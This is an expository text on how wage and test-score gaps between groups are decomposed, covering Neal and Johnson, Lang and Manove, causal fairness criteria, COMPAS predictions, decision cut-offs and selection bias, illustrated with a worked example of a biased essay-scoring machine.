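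*Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors* (Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov, 2003) describes an objection to Neal and Johnson that minority families may expect unfair rewards for their children's skills and so might invest less in them. Discrimination by employers would then lower test scores before anyone started work. Neal and Johnson had found that a higher score raised wages about as much for Black workers as for white workers, which gives little reason for such pessimism. But they conceded that parents and teenagers may have expected a smaller payoff, since an earlier study of Korean War draftees had found a much lower one for Black men in 1964.

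A different reply is based on education. Black Americans in the survey had about three-quarters of a year less schooling than white Americans on average. However, *Education and Labor-Market Discrimination* (Lang and Manove, 2006) reports that among people with the same AFQT score, Black men had about 1.2 years more schooling than white men, and Black women about 1.3 years more than white women. If employers reward schooling, Black workers should then earn more than white workers with equal scores, but Black men earned somewhat less.

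Lang and Manove therefore included both the test score and schooling. The table compares their results for men born after 1961 with those of Neal and Johnson, who preferred to leave schooling out but published estimates with it in an appendix. All figures are differences in log wages between Black and white men.

| Held constant, besides age | Neal and Johnson, wages in 1990–91 | Lang and Manove, wages in 1996–2000 |
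|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.244 | −0.36 |
| Schooling | −0.196 | −0.29 |
| Test score | −0.072 | −0.11 |
| Test score and schooling | −0.054 to −0.093 | −0.16 |

Controlling for more variables can make the unexplained part of a gap larger. In Lang and Manove's data, controlling for schooling as well as the test score raises the unexplained part of the Black-white gap in log wages from 0.11 to 0.16. Black men in this younger sample had about 0.9 years more schooling than white men with equal scores, and each year of schooling was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in log wages. Multiplying the two gives roughly the extra 0.05.

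Neal and Johnson left schooling out because discrimination may influence how long people study. Lang and Manove answer that this argument would be stronger if discrimination led Black students to leave school earlier. They imagine employers who pay every Black worker as if that worker had one year less education. Black students would respond by staying in school about a year longer than equally able white students. Black and white workers of equal ability would then earn the same wages, and an analyst who controlled only for ability would find no discrimination.

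They suggest this might happen because employers find it harder to judge the ability of Black applicants and so rely more on qualifications, which gives Black students more reason to obtain them. School quality was another possible explanation, since pupils at worse schools might need more years of schooling to reach the same score. But controlling for measures such as teachers' qualifications and pay left the wage gap at −0.14.

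Lang and Manove's theory predicts that Black workers of intermediate ability will earn more than equally able white workers. They acknowledge that the data do not show this. They conclude only that at least some of the wage gap probably reflects differential treatment by employers, and they still recommended controlling for both variables when they published the work in 2011.

The test score also depends on schooling. People who had spent longer in school by 1980 tended to score higher, and a later version of the study by Carneiro and colleagues found that the scores explained less of the wage gaps after adjusting for this.

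Fryer did not change his conclusion. In a 2022 Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Disparity Doesn't Necessarily Imply Racism* (Jayakumar, 2022), he credited Lang with correcting important issues but emphasised that Lang had found the same relationship between AFQT scores and wages. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because test scores account for a large part of the gap and a sizeable difference remains between men with equal scores and equal schooling.

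### Discrimination and the unexplained part

The unexplained part can include differences in proficiency as well as bias in the scoring, so it is not a reliable estimate of discrimination. In the worked example, an analyst who has only X would conclude that the machine takes off 0.3 points, when it takes off 0.1. The other 0.2 points come from a difference in proficiency among students with equal resources. Teachers' low expectations may have caused that difference, and many people would call that discrimination, but replacing the machine would not remove it.

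Measurement error can have the same effect even when the right variable is on the list. Suppose the agency uses a human score in place of proficiency, the human scorers favour neither group, and noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in their scores within each group. The coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. With the human score as the only variable, the explained part is 0.8 × (−0.7) = −0.56, which leaves −0.24 unexplained, more than twice the machine's actual deduction.

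The size of the unexplained gap can depend heavily on a single variable, as studies of young children's test scores show. In *The Black-White Test Score Gap Through Third Grade*, Fryer and Levitt found that a few background characteristics accounted for the whole gap when children started school, but that a large unexplained gap had appeared by the end of third grade. When Rothstein and Wozny (2012) added a measure of families' long-run income to the same controls, the unexplained third-grade gap fell below 0.15 standard deviations, less than half its earlier size. Part of the earlier unexplained gap was therefore associated with income differences that the original controls had missed.

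The unexplained part can also understate discrimination. In Lang and Manove's hypothetical example, employers discriminate against every Black worker, yet the unexplained part at equal ability is zero. Neal and Johnson were cautious about their results for women for a related reason. Wages are recorded only for women with jobs, so if highly skilled minority women were more likely than similar white women to need a job, comparing employed women would understate the discrimination minority women faced.

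### The causes of the explained part

An explained difference may itself result from unfair treatment. In the worked example, adding T to the list moves 0.2 points from the unexplained part to the explained part. If teachers' low expectations caused that 0.2-point difference, counting it as explained doesn't change its cause.

The second half of Neal and Johnson's study investigates where the skill gap came from. Black men scored 1.03 standard deviations lower than white men on the AFQT. Controlling for parents' education and occupations reduced the gap to 0.70, and adding family size and reading material at home reduced it to 0.57. With school measures added, the gap was 0.42, but these measures were available for only about half the men. Neal and Johnson also estimated that an extra year of schooling raised scores by 0.22 to 0.25 standard deviations, which is evidence against treating the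 AFQT as a measure of inborn ability. They wrote that past and current discrimination against Black families limits what parents can invest in their children.

The size of the explained part also depends on how much employers pay for skill. Suppose one group scores a standard deviation lower than another, and the wage return to a standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The explained part doubles even though nobody's skills have changed. Something similar appears to have happened in the United States. Thompson reports in *Human Capital and Black-White Earnings Gaps, 1966-2017* that education and test performance explained much more of the earnings gap among men over time, almost entirely because the returns to both grew rather than because racial differences in skills changed.

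A badly chosen control variable can even hide the bias an analyst is looking for. Suppose the machine in the worked example also scored last year's essays, with the same deduction and no noise, and students' proficiency has not changed. The average gap in last year's scores is −0.8, and they predict this year's scores with a coefficient of 1. An analyst who controlled for last year's scores would report that the whole gap was explained, even though the machine would still be taking 0.1 points off every member of the disadvantaged group.

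### Decomposition as description

The explained and unexplained parts always add up to the gap, whatever caused it, and calculating them requires only ordinary regressions. An analyst can use the split to describe how much of a gap is associated with each measured difference, without claiming that changing those differences would close it.

Such a description can help researchers decide what to investigate. Neal and Johnson found that test scores accounted for far more of the wage gap than years of schooling did, which is a good reason to study what children learn and not only how long they stay in school. A testing agency could also repeat the decomposition every year, with the same variables measured in the same way. If the unexplained part grew from −0.3 to −0.4 after the agency introduced a new scoring engine, the agency would have a reason to examine the engine.

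Yu and Elwert (2024), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, point out that the standard method is not designed to answer causal questions. Its parts describe the effects of a particular variable, such as college graduation, only if two assumptions hold. Within each group, nothing omitted from the regression may confound the variable's relationship with the outcome, and the regressions must have the correct form.

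The first assumption is hard to defend for Fryer's 72% reduction. Jackson and VanderWeele note that he did not adjust for family circumstances in childhood, which may affect both test scores and adult wages. Some of the reduction might therefore be due to those circumstances rather than the skills the test measures, so they reanalysed the data to estimate the effect of equalising the scores alone.

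## Causal definitions of bias: direct, indirect and spurious effects

A causal diagram determines the order in which variables should enter a regression. In the worked example, resources (X) come before proficiency (T), so the gap of −0.8 points divides into −0.5 from background, −0.2 from the effect of group membership (R) on proficiency, and −0.1 from the machine. The diagram gives each number a causal interpretation, but only if the diagram is correct.

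### Dividing a gap by its causes

Causal definitions compare the scores one student would receive in different circumstances. Let S(1) be a student's score as a member of the disadvantaged group and S(0) the same student's score outside it, with the same resources in both cases. T(1) and T(0) are the student's proficiency in each case. S(1, T(0)) is the score the machine would give the student as a member of the group, but with the proficiency they would have had outside the group. Nobody can observe this score, because it combines two situations that never occur together.

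With E standing for an average over all students, the definitions are:

Total effect = E[S(1)] − E[S(0)]

Natural direct effect = E[S(1, T(0))] − E[S(0)]

Natural indirect effect = E[S(1)] − E[S(1, T(0))]

Spurious part = E[S | R = 1] − E[S | R = 0] − total effect

The total effect is the average change in score if students belonged to the disadvantaged group instead of the other. The direct effect is the change if only the machine's treatment of them differed. The indirect effect is the further change when their proficiency also changes in response. Judea Pearl, who defined these effects in 2001, called them natural because each student has the proficiency that would have arisen naturally, rather than a level the analyst sets. The spurious part is the rest of the group gap, which comes from shared history or background.

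Suppose half the students in the worked example belong to the disadvantaged group, so that resources average −0.5 overall. If everyone were outside the group, proficiency and scores would both average −0.25. If the machine then deducted 0.1 points from every score, the average score would fall to −0.35, a direct effect of −0.1. If everyone's proficiency also fell by 0.2, the average score would fall to −0.55, an indirect effect of −0.2. The total effect is therefore −0.3, and the remaining −0.5 of the observed −0.8 gap is spurious.

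Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, prove that any group gap splits into direct, indirect and spurious parts in this way, even when the equations are not linear. They define the indirect effect for a move in the opposite direction, so it has a minus sign in their formula. The direction matters when group membership changes how much proficiency affects the score. Suppose the machine gave members of the disadvantaged group 1.2 points per point of proficiency and also subtracted 0.1. A student whose proficiency would be 0 outside the group and −0.2 inside it would then lose 0.1 points directly and 0.24 indirectly, for a total effect of −0.34. If the analyst instead calculated the indirect effect at the other group's rate of one point per point, it would be −0.2, and the two effects would add up to only −0.3.

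An average effect can also hide discrimination that runs in opposite directions. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than an equally qualified young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an equally qualified older woman. Half the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect of sex is zero. Averaged over only the female applicants, who are younger on average than the male applicants, the effect is a 3.6-point disadvantage for women. Among young applicants, the disadvantage is 20 points. A nonzero direct effect shows that direct discrimination exists if the diagram is correct, but an effect of zero does not rule it out.

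### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the best-known causal criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For test scores, the condition is

P(S(1) = s | R = r, X = x, T = t) = P(S(0) = s | R = r, X = x, T = t)

for every score s and every kind of student. Unlike a zero average effect, it has to hold for each combination of characteristics, so gains for some students cannot offset losses for others.

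An analyst checks counterfactual fairness in three steps, shown here for a typical member of the disadvantaged group with resources of −1, a proficiency of −0.7 and a score of −0.8. The analyst first works out the student's noise terms, which are all zero. The analyst then changes R from 1 to 0, keeping the noise and resources fixed, and finally recomputes everything that depends on R. Proficiency becomes 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, and the score also becomes −0.5. The student would have scored 0.3 points higher outside the group, so the machine's scores are not counterfactually fair.

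Matching on proficiency gives a smaller figure because it compares the student with someone outside the group whose proficiency is also −0.7. That person scores −0.7, which is 0.1 points more than the student. Matching takes the student's proficiency as given, whereas counterfactual fairness also accounts for how the disadvantage changed it. The 0.2 points that the student lost through, say, teachers' low expectations therefore count as unfair under counterfactual fairness, even though the machine measured the resulting proficiency correctly.

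A correction that satisfies one criterion will then violate the other. The table shows what happens if the agency adds a fixed number of points to every score in the disadvantaged group.

| Points added | Group gap | Difference at equal proficiency | Effect of belonging to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.5 |

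Adding 0.3 points makes the scores counterfactually fair, but members of the disadvantaged group then score 0.2 points more than equally proficient people outside it. Someone who wants the score to measure current skill would call that a new bias. Counterfactual fairness also leaves a gap of −0.5, because in this diagram group membership does not cause the shortage of resources.

Kusner and colleagues illustrated the criterion with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from college grades and scores on the law school admission test (LSAT). They believed that race and sex bias all three measures, so they could not use any of them directly. One of their models instead infers the student's knowledge, a hidden variable that influences college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. Another predicts college grades and LSAT scores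 from race and sex and keeps only the residuals, the amounts by which each student does better or worse than predicted. Both models lost some accuracy.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small. It uses the same survey to compare Black and white students. A predictor based on inferred knowledge had a root-mean-square error of 1.086. A more accurate existing method had an error of 1.052 but scored 0.088 on the study's measure of unfairness. The new method had an error of 1.054 and an unfairness score of 0.009. Its guarantee still depends on the causal model, and bias may persist if the inferred ability remains associated with race.

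Whether the residual method is counterfactually fair depends on the causal diagram. In the worked example, a regression of scores on group membership alone has a coefficient of −0.8, so using the residuals amounts to adding 0.8 points to each score in the disadvantaged group. This adjustment would be counterfactually fair if group membership caused the shortage of resources. In the example it does not, so the residuals favour the disadvantaged group by 0.5 points, as shown in the last row of the table.

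### Permitted paths and business necessity

Many people think that some effects of group membership are acceptable. Nabi and Shpitser argued in *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) that discrimination consists of effects along particular paths in the causal diagram, and that the choice of paths is a "domain specific issue". Chiappa and Gillam combined this idea with counterfactual fairness in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018). Under their criterion, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's group been different along the unfair paths only. If every path is unfair, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness.

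Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues describe the calculation in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). Suppose that only the path from group membership (R) through proficiency to the score is unfair. The analyst goes through the diagram twice. On the first pass, the typical student from the disadvantaged group has a proficiency of −0.7 and a score of −0.8. On the second pass, the analyst sets R to 0 for the arrow into proficiency but leaves it at 1 for the arrow into the score. Proficiency rises to −0.5, the machine still subtracts 0.1 points, and the score is −0.6. The effect along the chosen path is the difference between the two scores, 0.2 points.

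The table shows which parts of the gap each criterion rejects in the worked example.

| Criterion | Machine (−0.1) | Through proficiency (−0.2) | Background (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores at equal proficiency (no DIF) | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Path-specific fairness, if the path through proficiency is fair | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Counterfactual fairness | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
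| Equal average scores | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

American discrimination law also allows some differences and forbids others. Under the business necessity defence, an employer may be able to keep a practice that disadvantages one group if the practice is necessary for the job. Plečko and Bareinboim translate this defence into a list of permitted causal paths. They associate the direct effect with disparate treatment, which bars treating people differently because of their group, and the indirect and spurious effects with disparate impact, which concerns apparently neutral practices that harm one group more than another.

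Plečko and Bareinboim use the example of a study of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where male applicants were 14% more likely than female applicants to get a place. Applicants chose which department to apply to, and that choice affected their chances. The university could not defend admitting people on the basis of sex, but many would accept admissions decisions that depended on the choice of department. Plečko and Bareinboim note that even if the university did not discriminate, society may still be at fault for discouraging women from applying to certain departments.

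Data alone cannot determine whether the path through department choice should be on the list. In the worked example, the testing agency would presumably permit the path through proficiency, because the test is meant to measure proficiency, and would accept responsibility for 0.1 points. Parents who blame the schools for teachers' low expectations could reasonably object to 0.3, even if they agreed with the agency about every arrow and every number. Permitting the path through proficiency is much the same decision as treating proficiency as an allowable covariate, so the causal approach still requires the value judgement involved in choosing what to match on.

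Forbidding a path can make a predictor less accurate, which may influence the decision to forbid it. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), Plečko and Bareinboim measure how much a predictor's error grows as each path is closed, and conclude from several real data sets that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They also cite Nilforoshan and colleagues, who found that a decision policy satisfying a causal fairness criterion almost always has an alternative with the same group gap and a better overall result. These objections are serious if the recorded outcome is a sound measure of success, but weaker if it is biased, because a predictor that stops reproducing the bias will then seem less accurate.

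### Assumptions behind the estimates

Direct and indirect effects involve scores that nobody can observe, so an analyst has to construct them from the scores of other people. For students outside the disadvantaged group, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, derive a formula equivalent to

E[S(1, T(0)) | R = 0] = Σ E[S | R = 1, x, t] × P(t | R = 0, x) × P(x | R = 0),

where the sum runs over all levels of resources x and proficiency t. The analyst finds the average score of disadvantaged students at each combination of resources and proficiency, and then averages these figures using the mix of combinations found in the other group. The result is valid under the following assumptions.

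- **For the total effect and the spurious part**, the data must include every common cause of group membership and the score, and group membership must not influence any of these causes.
- **For the direct and indirect effects**, the data must also include an accurate measure of proficiency and every common cause of proficiency and the score. In addition, among students with the same group and resources, the proficiency a student would have outside the group must not help predict how the machine would score that student at a given proficiency inside it. No experiment can check this last assumption, because it concerns two situations that cannot both occur.
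- **For all the parts**, both groups must include students at each relevant level of resources and, for the direct and indirect effects, proficiency. Otherwise the regression has to extrapolate.

The table shows what an analyst would find in the worked example if some of these assumptions failed. In the rows with a human score, the analyst uses that score in place of proficiency.

| Data or diagram | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
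|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagram, accurate data | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Resources missing from the data | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Diagram has an arrow from group membership to resources | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Proficiency missing from the data | −0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unbiased but noisy human score | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.5 |
| Exact human score with the machine's 0.1-point deduction | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

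With test data, the assumption most likely to fail is that the analyst can measure proficiency accurately. In the row for the noisy human score, resources and proficiency are each assumed to have a variance of 1 within each group, and noise to make up a fifth of the variance in human scores. This noise makes the machine's bias look 50% larger than it is. A biased substitute for proficiency is worse, because if human scorers take the same 0.1 points off answers from the disadvantaged group, the direct effect appears to be zero and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the machine is unbiased. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, propose criteria based on causal diagrams for when such a substitute is biased, and ask how far it can support conclusions about fairness on the variable it replaces.

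An unmeasured common cause of proficiency and the score can also distort the estimate of the direct effect. Suppose that students who type quickly get more writing practice, and that the machine gives longer answers extra credit. Typing speed would then affect both proficiency and the score. If the records omit typing speed, holding proficiency constant can create a difference between groups that is unrelated to how the machine scores them, because proficiency is a collider, affected by both group and typing speed.

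Separating indirect from spurious effects depends on background records that testing agencies seldom have in full. Mahajan, in *CausalFairnessInAction*, applied such a decomposition to the law-school survey. A model's predicted grades were 0.978 higher on average for white students than for Black students. Mahajan attributes 0.554 of this gap to a direct effect, 0.429 to college grades and LSAT scores, and nothing to spurious association; these are estimates and do not add up exactly. The spurious part is zero by assumption, because the causal diagram had no confounders. Family wealth, for example, could affect law-school grades through college grades and LSAT scores, which the analysis would count as an indirect effect, or through the need to take a job during law school, which it would count as direct. Neither influence needs to be an effect of race.

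The direct effect is thus a remainder, like the unexplained part of a regression. It contains every influence of group membership that does not pass through a mediator the analyst included. Mahajan describes the 0.554 as direct discrimination, but the data are not enough to establish that.

### Statistical and predictive parity

Groups that differ in their rate of success generally cannot have both equal selection rates (statistical parity) and equal predictive value (predictive parity). In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) argue that these requirements are opposite ends of a single scale, and that the position on the scale depends on which causal paths are permitted.

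Under their rule, group membership must have no effect on the prediction along a forbidden path. Along a permitted path, its effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the actual outcome. Earlier work on path-specific fairness did not limit effects along permitted paths, so a prediction could exaggerate a real difference without breaking any rule.

Suppose a school uses this year's score to predict next year's writing, and that next year's result exactly equals proficiency. The gap in results then has a direct part of 0, an indirect part of −0.2 and a spurious part of −0.5. Predictions that follow the rule would have these gaps:

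| Permitted paths | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Through proficiency | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Through background | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| All | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

The first row is statistical parity, and the last corresponds to predictive parity. The machine's own effect of −0.1 violates the rule in every row, because next year's results contain no such effect.

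Plečko and Bareinboim tested the rule on COMPAS, Northpointe's system, which courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. They treated age and sex as background variables, and juvenile offences, earlier offences and the degree of the current charge as mediators. In their scenario, a court permits differences due to age and sex but no others. The table gives the gap between non-white and white defendants in percentage points, with signs changed where needed so that the parts add up.

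| Part of the gap | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Plečko and Bareinboim's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 | 6.00 | −0.72 |
| Indirect | 5.06 | 7.73 | 0.25 |
| Spurious | 3.17 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Total | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

Northpointe's predictions fail on both forbidden paths, the direct and the indirect. The direct effect is 6 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, while actual reoffending shows no clear direct effect. The spurious effect passes because it does not differ significantly from the spurious effect for actual reoffending. In the alternative predictions, neither the direct nor the indirect effect differs significantly from zero.

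The evidence against Northpointe is strongest for the direct effect, which would fail even if the court permitted every path. But this effect is again what is left after accounting for the three mediators, so it would include the influence of any other factor, such as employment, that the predictions relied on and that differed by race. The figures for actual reoffending come from official records, so they also depend on whom the police arrest.

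Even after the reconciliation, a court that wanted both kinds of parity would have to give one up, because the two still conflict mathematically. With the rule, the court can choose by deciding which causes of a difference are acceptable, and that question is easier to debate than a choice between two formulas.

Permitting every path also does not guarantee predictive parity, because the rule compares averages. Suppose the school's prediction were proficiency plus random noise, with noise making up a fifth of the variance within each group. The parts would exactly match those of next year's results. Yet among students with a prediction of 0, those in the disadvantaged group would on average do 0.14 points worse than the others. Plečko and Bareinboim show that predictive parity holds when the prediction equals the average outcome for each combination of group, background and mediators, which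 the noise prevents here.

### Cut-offs that widen a gap

A prediction may satisfy all these rules and still lead to a large disparity when someone uses it to make decisions. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. It now trains a model on those decisions, with sex as the only input. The model correctly gives each woman a 49% chance of being hired and each man a 51% chance. If the company then hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%, it hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

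They measure the cut-off's contribution by subtracting each person's predicted probability from the decision (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), and call the difference the margin complement. It is 0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, so the cut-off accounts for 98 of the 100 points. A cut-off can also narrow a gap. If one group had a 60% chance and the other a 90% chance, everyone would be hired and the 30-point gap would disappear.

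The same subtraction works for each path. Suppose a college estimates each applicant's chance of graduating as 0.1 + 0.5W, where W is the applicant's school record, and adds 0.05 for members of the advantaged group. Records are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the disadvantaged group and from 0.1 to 1.1 in the advantaged group. The average estimated chance is 10 percentage points higher in the advantaged group, with 5 points direct and 5 through school records. If the college admits applicants with an estimated chance of at least 50%, disadvantaged applicants need a record of 0.8 and advantaged applicants need 0.7. The college then admits 20% of disadvantaged applicants and 40% of advantaged applicants, which doubles the gap to 20 percentage points, with 10 points direct and 10 through school records.

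Deciding which paths are permitted therefore does not settle whether a cut-off may enlarge the differences that pass along them. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish weak business necessity, which allows a permitted difference in the predicted probabilities but does not let the cut-off add to it, from strong business necessity, which lets the cut-off add any amount. The college could defend the 5 points that come through school records on either version, but the further 5 points only on the strong one.

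One of their data analyses uses American census records from 2018. In the scenario, a government department gives a starting bonus to new employees whose predicted chance of earning more than $50,000, the median salary, is above 50%. Sex had a direct effect on earnings in favour of men, and the cut-off added significantly to it. Men also benefited indirectly, through mediators such as education and type of work, but the cut-off did not add significantly to this indirect effect. The spurious effects did not differ significantly from zero. Investigators in the scenario ask the department to eliminate the cut-off's direct contribution. In a separate analysis of COMPAS, also with a 50% cut-off, the cut-off had a pronounced effect along all three paths (direct, indirect and spurious).

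The choice of threshold can affect measured bias as much as the choice of model. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) examined systems that label people and objects in photographs. It used an earlier measure of how much a model exaggerates associations in its training data. Changing only the threshold for assigning a label reduced the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001.

Two groups can therefore have the same average score but different pass rates. Suppose scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same average, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. With a cut-off one point above the average, about 16% of the first group and about 2% of the second would pass. An agency could equalise the pass rates with a separate cut-off for each group. Plečko and Bareinboim show that this changes only the direct effect, since two people with the same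 score could then receive different decisions because of their group.

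## What happens when test performance is held constant

To judge whether a decision was fair, analysts often compare people with the same test score, as Neal and Johnson did with wages. This is convenient because scores are recorded and proficiency is not. But holding a score constant can hide a disparity, reverse the conclusion about whether a decision was fair, or make a disparity appear between groups that do not differ.

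### Three numerical cases

The first two cases use the worked example, in which the machine takes 0.1 points off the score (S) of every member of the disadvantaged group (R = 1) at a given level of proficiency (T). A college uses the scores to give each applicant a priority (D) for a place.

If the college sets D = S, two applicants with the same score always have the same priority, so the gap at equal scores is zero. But members of the disadvantaged group have 0.1 points less priority than equally proficient applicants outside it, because the machine scores them 0.1 points too low and the college uses that score unchanged. Matching on the score cannot detect this error, whatever its size, since the gap at equal scores would still be zero if the machine took off 10 points.

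A college that knew about the error might add the 0.1 points back, so that D = S + 0.1R. Since S = T − 0.1R + u₃, the R terms cancel, leaving D = T + u₃. Equally proficient applicants then have the same priority on average. Among applicants with equal scores, however, members of the disadvantaged group have priority 0.1 points higher, and an analyst who matched on the score would report a preference in their favour.

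| Rule | Group gap in D | Gap at equal scores | Gap at equal proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = S | −0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| D = S + 0.05R | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| D = S + 0.1R | −0.7 | +0.1 | 0 |

In the middle row, the college corrects half of the error, and the two comparisons give opposite results. The college's own records of scores, groups and priorities are not enough to tell a correction from a preference, which requires separate evidence about the scoring.

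The third case has different equations:

S = −R + U + e

Y = U

Here U is a skill, e is noise, and Y is later performance, such as the quality of a student's college work. U and e follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent of R and of each other. Average later performance is therefore 0 in both groups, although the test lowers the score of every member of the disadvantaged group by one point.

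Consider the students who score exactly s. For those outside the disadvantaged group, U + e = s. Because U and e have the same distribution, each makes up half of the sum on average, so their average skill is s/2. For members of the disadvantaged group, U + e = s + 1, and their average skill is (s + 1)/2. The difference in later performance at equal scores is

(s + 1)/2 − s/2 = 0.5.

A regression of Y on S and R gives the same result, Y = 0.5S + 0.5R + error. The score is a collider because group membership and skill both influence it. Students who reach a given score despite the deduction have, on average, more skill and more luck than other students with that score.

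The 0.5 is accurate as a prediction, and Cleary's rule would correctly find that the test underpredicts the disadvantaged group's performance. But it would be a mistake to attribute the 0.5 to something that happened after the test. An analyst looking for bias in college grades might conclude that instructors favour the disadvantaged group, when they grade everyone's work alike.

When the relationship between S and Y has the same slope b in both groups, the general formula is

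difference in Y at equal scores = gap in Y − b × gap in S.

In the third case, the difference at equal scores is 0 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. In the worked example with noisy scoring, the difference in proficiency at equal scores is −0.7 − 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.06. A difference at equal scores therefore appears whenever the gap in Y is not b times the gap in S, even if nobody treated the groups differently after the test.

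### Studying only the people who were admitted

The same distortion can arise without any statistical controls when a study includes only enrolled students, because this holds admission constant and admission depends on the score. If the college in the third case admits every applicant who scores at least 0, it admits 50% of applicants outside the disadvantaged group and 24% of those in it. The admitted students' later performance averages 0.56 outside the group and 0.92 in it, so the disadvantaged group appears 0.35 points ahead, even though the two groups have the same average performance among all applicants.

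Unequal admission rates do not always distort a comparison. In *The Target Study*, Jackson, Hsu and colleagues (2022) explain that selection creates an association if the ratio of the groups' selection rates varies with something else that affects the outcome. For example, half of the applicants in each group might be strong students. If a college admits 40% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones from the first group, and 20% and 10% from the second, the ratio is one half for both kinds of applicant. Two-thirds of the admitted students in each group are then strong. But if the college admits only 5% of the second group's weak applicants, the ratio for weak applicants falls to one quarter, and 80% of that group's admitted students are strong.

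Selection also complicates the economist Gary Becker's outcome test, a popular check on decisions that compares how well the selected members of each group do later. Under this test, a higher repayment rate among minority borrowers than among white borrowers suggests that the lender held minority applicants to a higher standard. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that lends only to applicants with at least a 90% chance will see repayment rates of 95% for white borrowers and 99% for Black borrowers, even though it applied the same standard to everyone.

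Whether to remove the effects of selection depends on the population of interest. Jackson and colleagues study the control of high blood pressure, using patients enrolled in an online health portal as an example. They describe four designs:

- The first compares the enrolled patients as they are, so whatever selection contributed to the disparity stays in.
- The second reweights enrolled patients to resemble a broader population that includes patients who never enrolled.
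- The third reweights them to resemble only the patients who did not enrol.
- The fourth estimates the disparity that would exist if enrolment no longer depended on both social group and the other factors that affect blood pressure.

The second and third designs assume that enrolment is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics. That would be hard to defend for a college, since attending it presumably changes what students learn. The fourth design allows for such an effect but still requires data on the factors that influence both selection and the outcome. None of these three designs works with a strict cut-off on the score, because there are then no low-scoring admitted students to stand in for those the college rejected.

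Jackson and colleagues treat only some selection as an error to remove, because the students at a college are a meaningful population in themselves and the college can change its admissions rules. They are more concerned about selection that favours the disadvantaged group, as in the third case, because it can mask disparities from other sources. They suggest reporting both the first and fourth designs to show how much selection contributes.

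### Discrimination at one stage of a process

Some questions can only be answered by comparing people with equal scores. For example, an admissions officer receives the scores and cannot change them, so an analyst who wants to know whether the officer treats applicants differently because of their group has to compare applicants with the same scores. In the first numerical case, the gap at equal scores is zero, which correctly shows that the college added no bias of its own.

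*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) explains when such an answer is possible even if an earlier stage was discriminatory. It responds to Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, who argue that researchers cannot detect discrimination in the use of force from police records without implausible assumptions, since the records cover only people officers chose to stop, perhaps because of their race.

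The main example is a prosecutor who reads files on arrested people and decides whom to charge. The police officer perceived each person's race before the arrest, but the prosecutor perceives it afterward, when the arrest and the contents of the file are already fixed. The quantity of interest is the average of D(b) − D(w) among arrested people, where D(b) is the charging decision if the file describes the person as Black and D(w) is the decision if it describes the same person as white.

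An analyst can estimate this average under two conditions. The first, which Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability, is that among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, perceived race is unrelated to D(b) and D(w). In practice, the data must include essentially everything that affects the prosecutor's decision and differs between the groups. The second, overlap, is that every kind of case could involve either a Black person or a white person. The analyst then computes the difference in charging rates between the groups within each kind of case and averages these differences, weighting each by that kind of case's share of all arrests.

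The test used simulated data in which the police arrested Black people more readily and wrote less favourable reports about them. When the analysis included the prosecutor's full information (race, criminal history and the officer's report), it correctly estimated discrimination in charging, regardless of how much there was in arrests. Without the report, it underestimated discrimination in charging, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 1% to 30% of the time.

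The method also explains why the third numerical case goes wrong. Instructors see the quality of students' work, but an analyst with only test scores does not. Students with equal scores therefore differ in something that affects their grades, so the first condition fails. If the analyst had a record of U, holding it constant would reduce the difference to zero.

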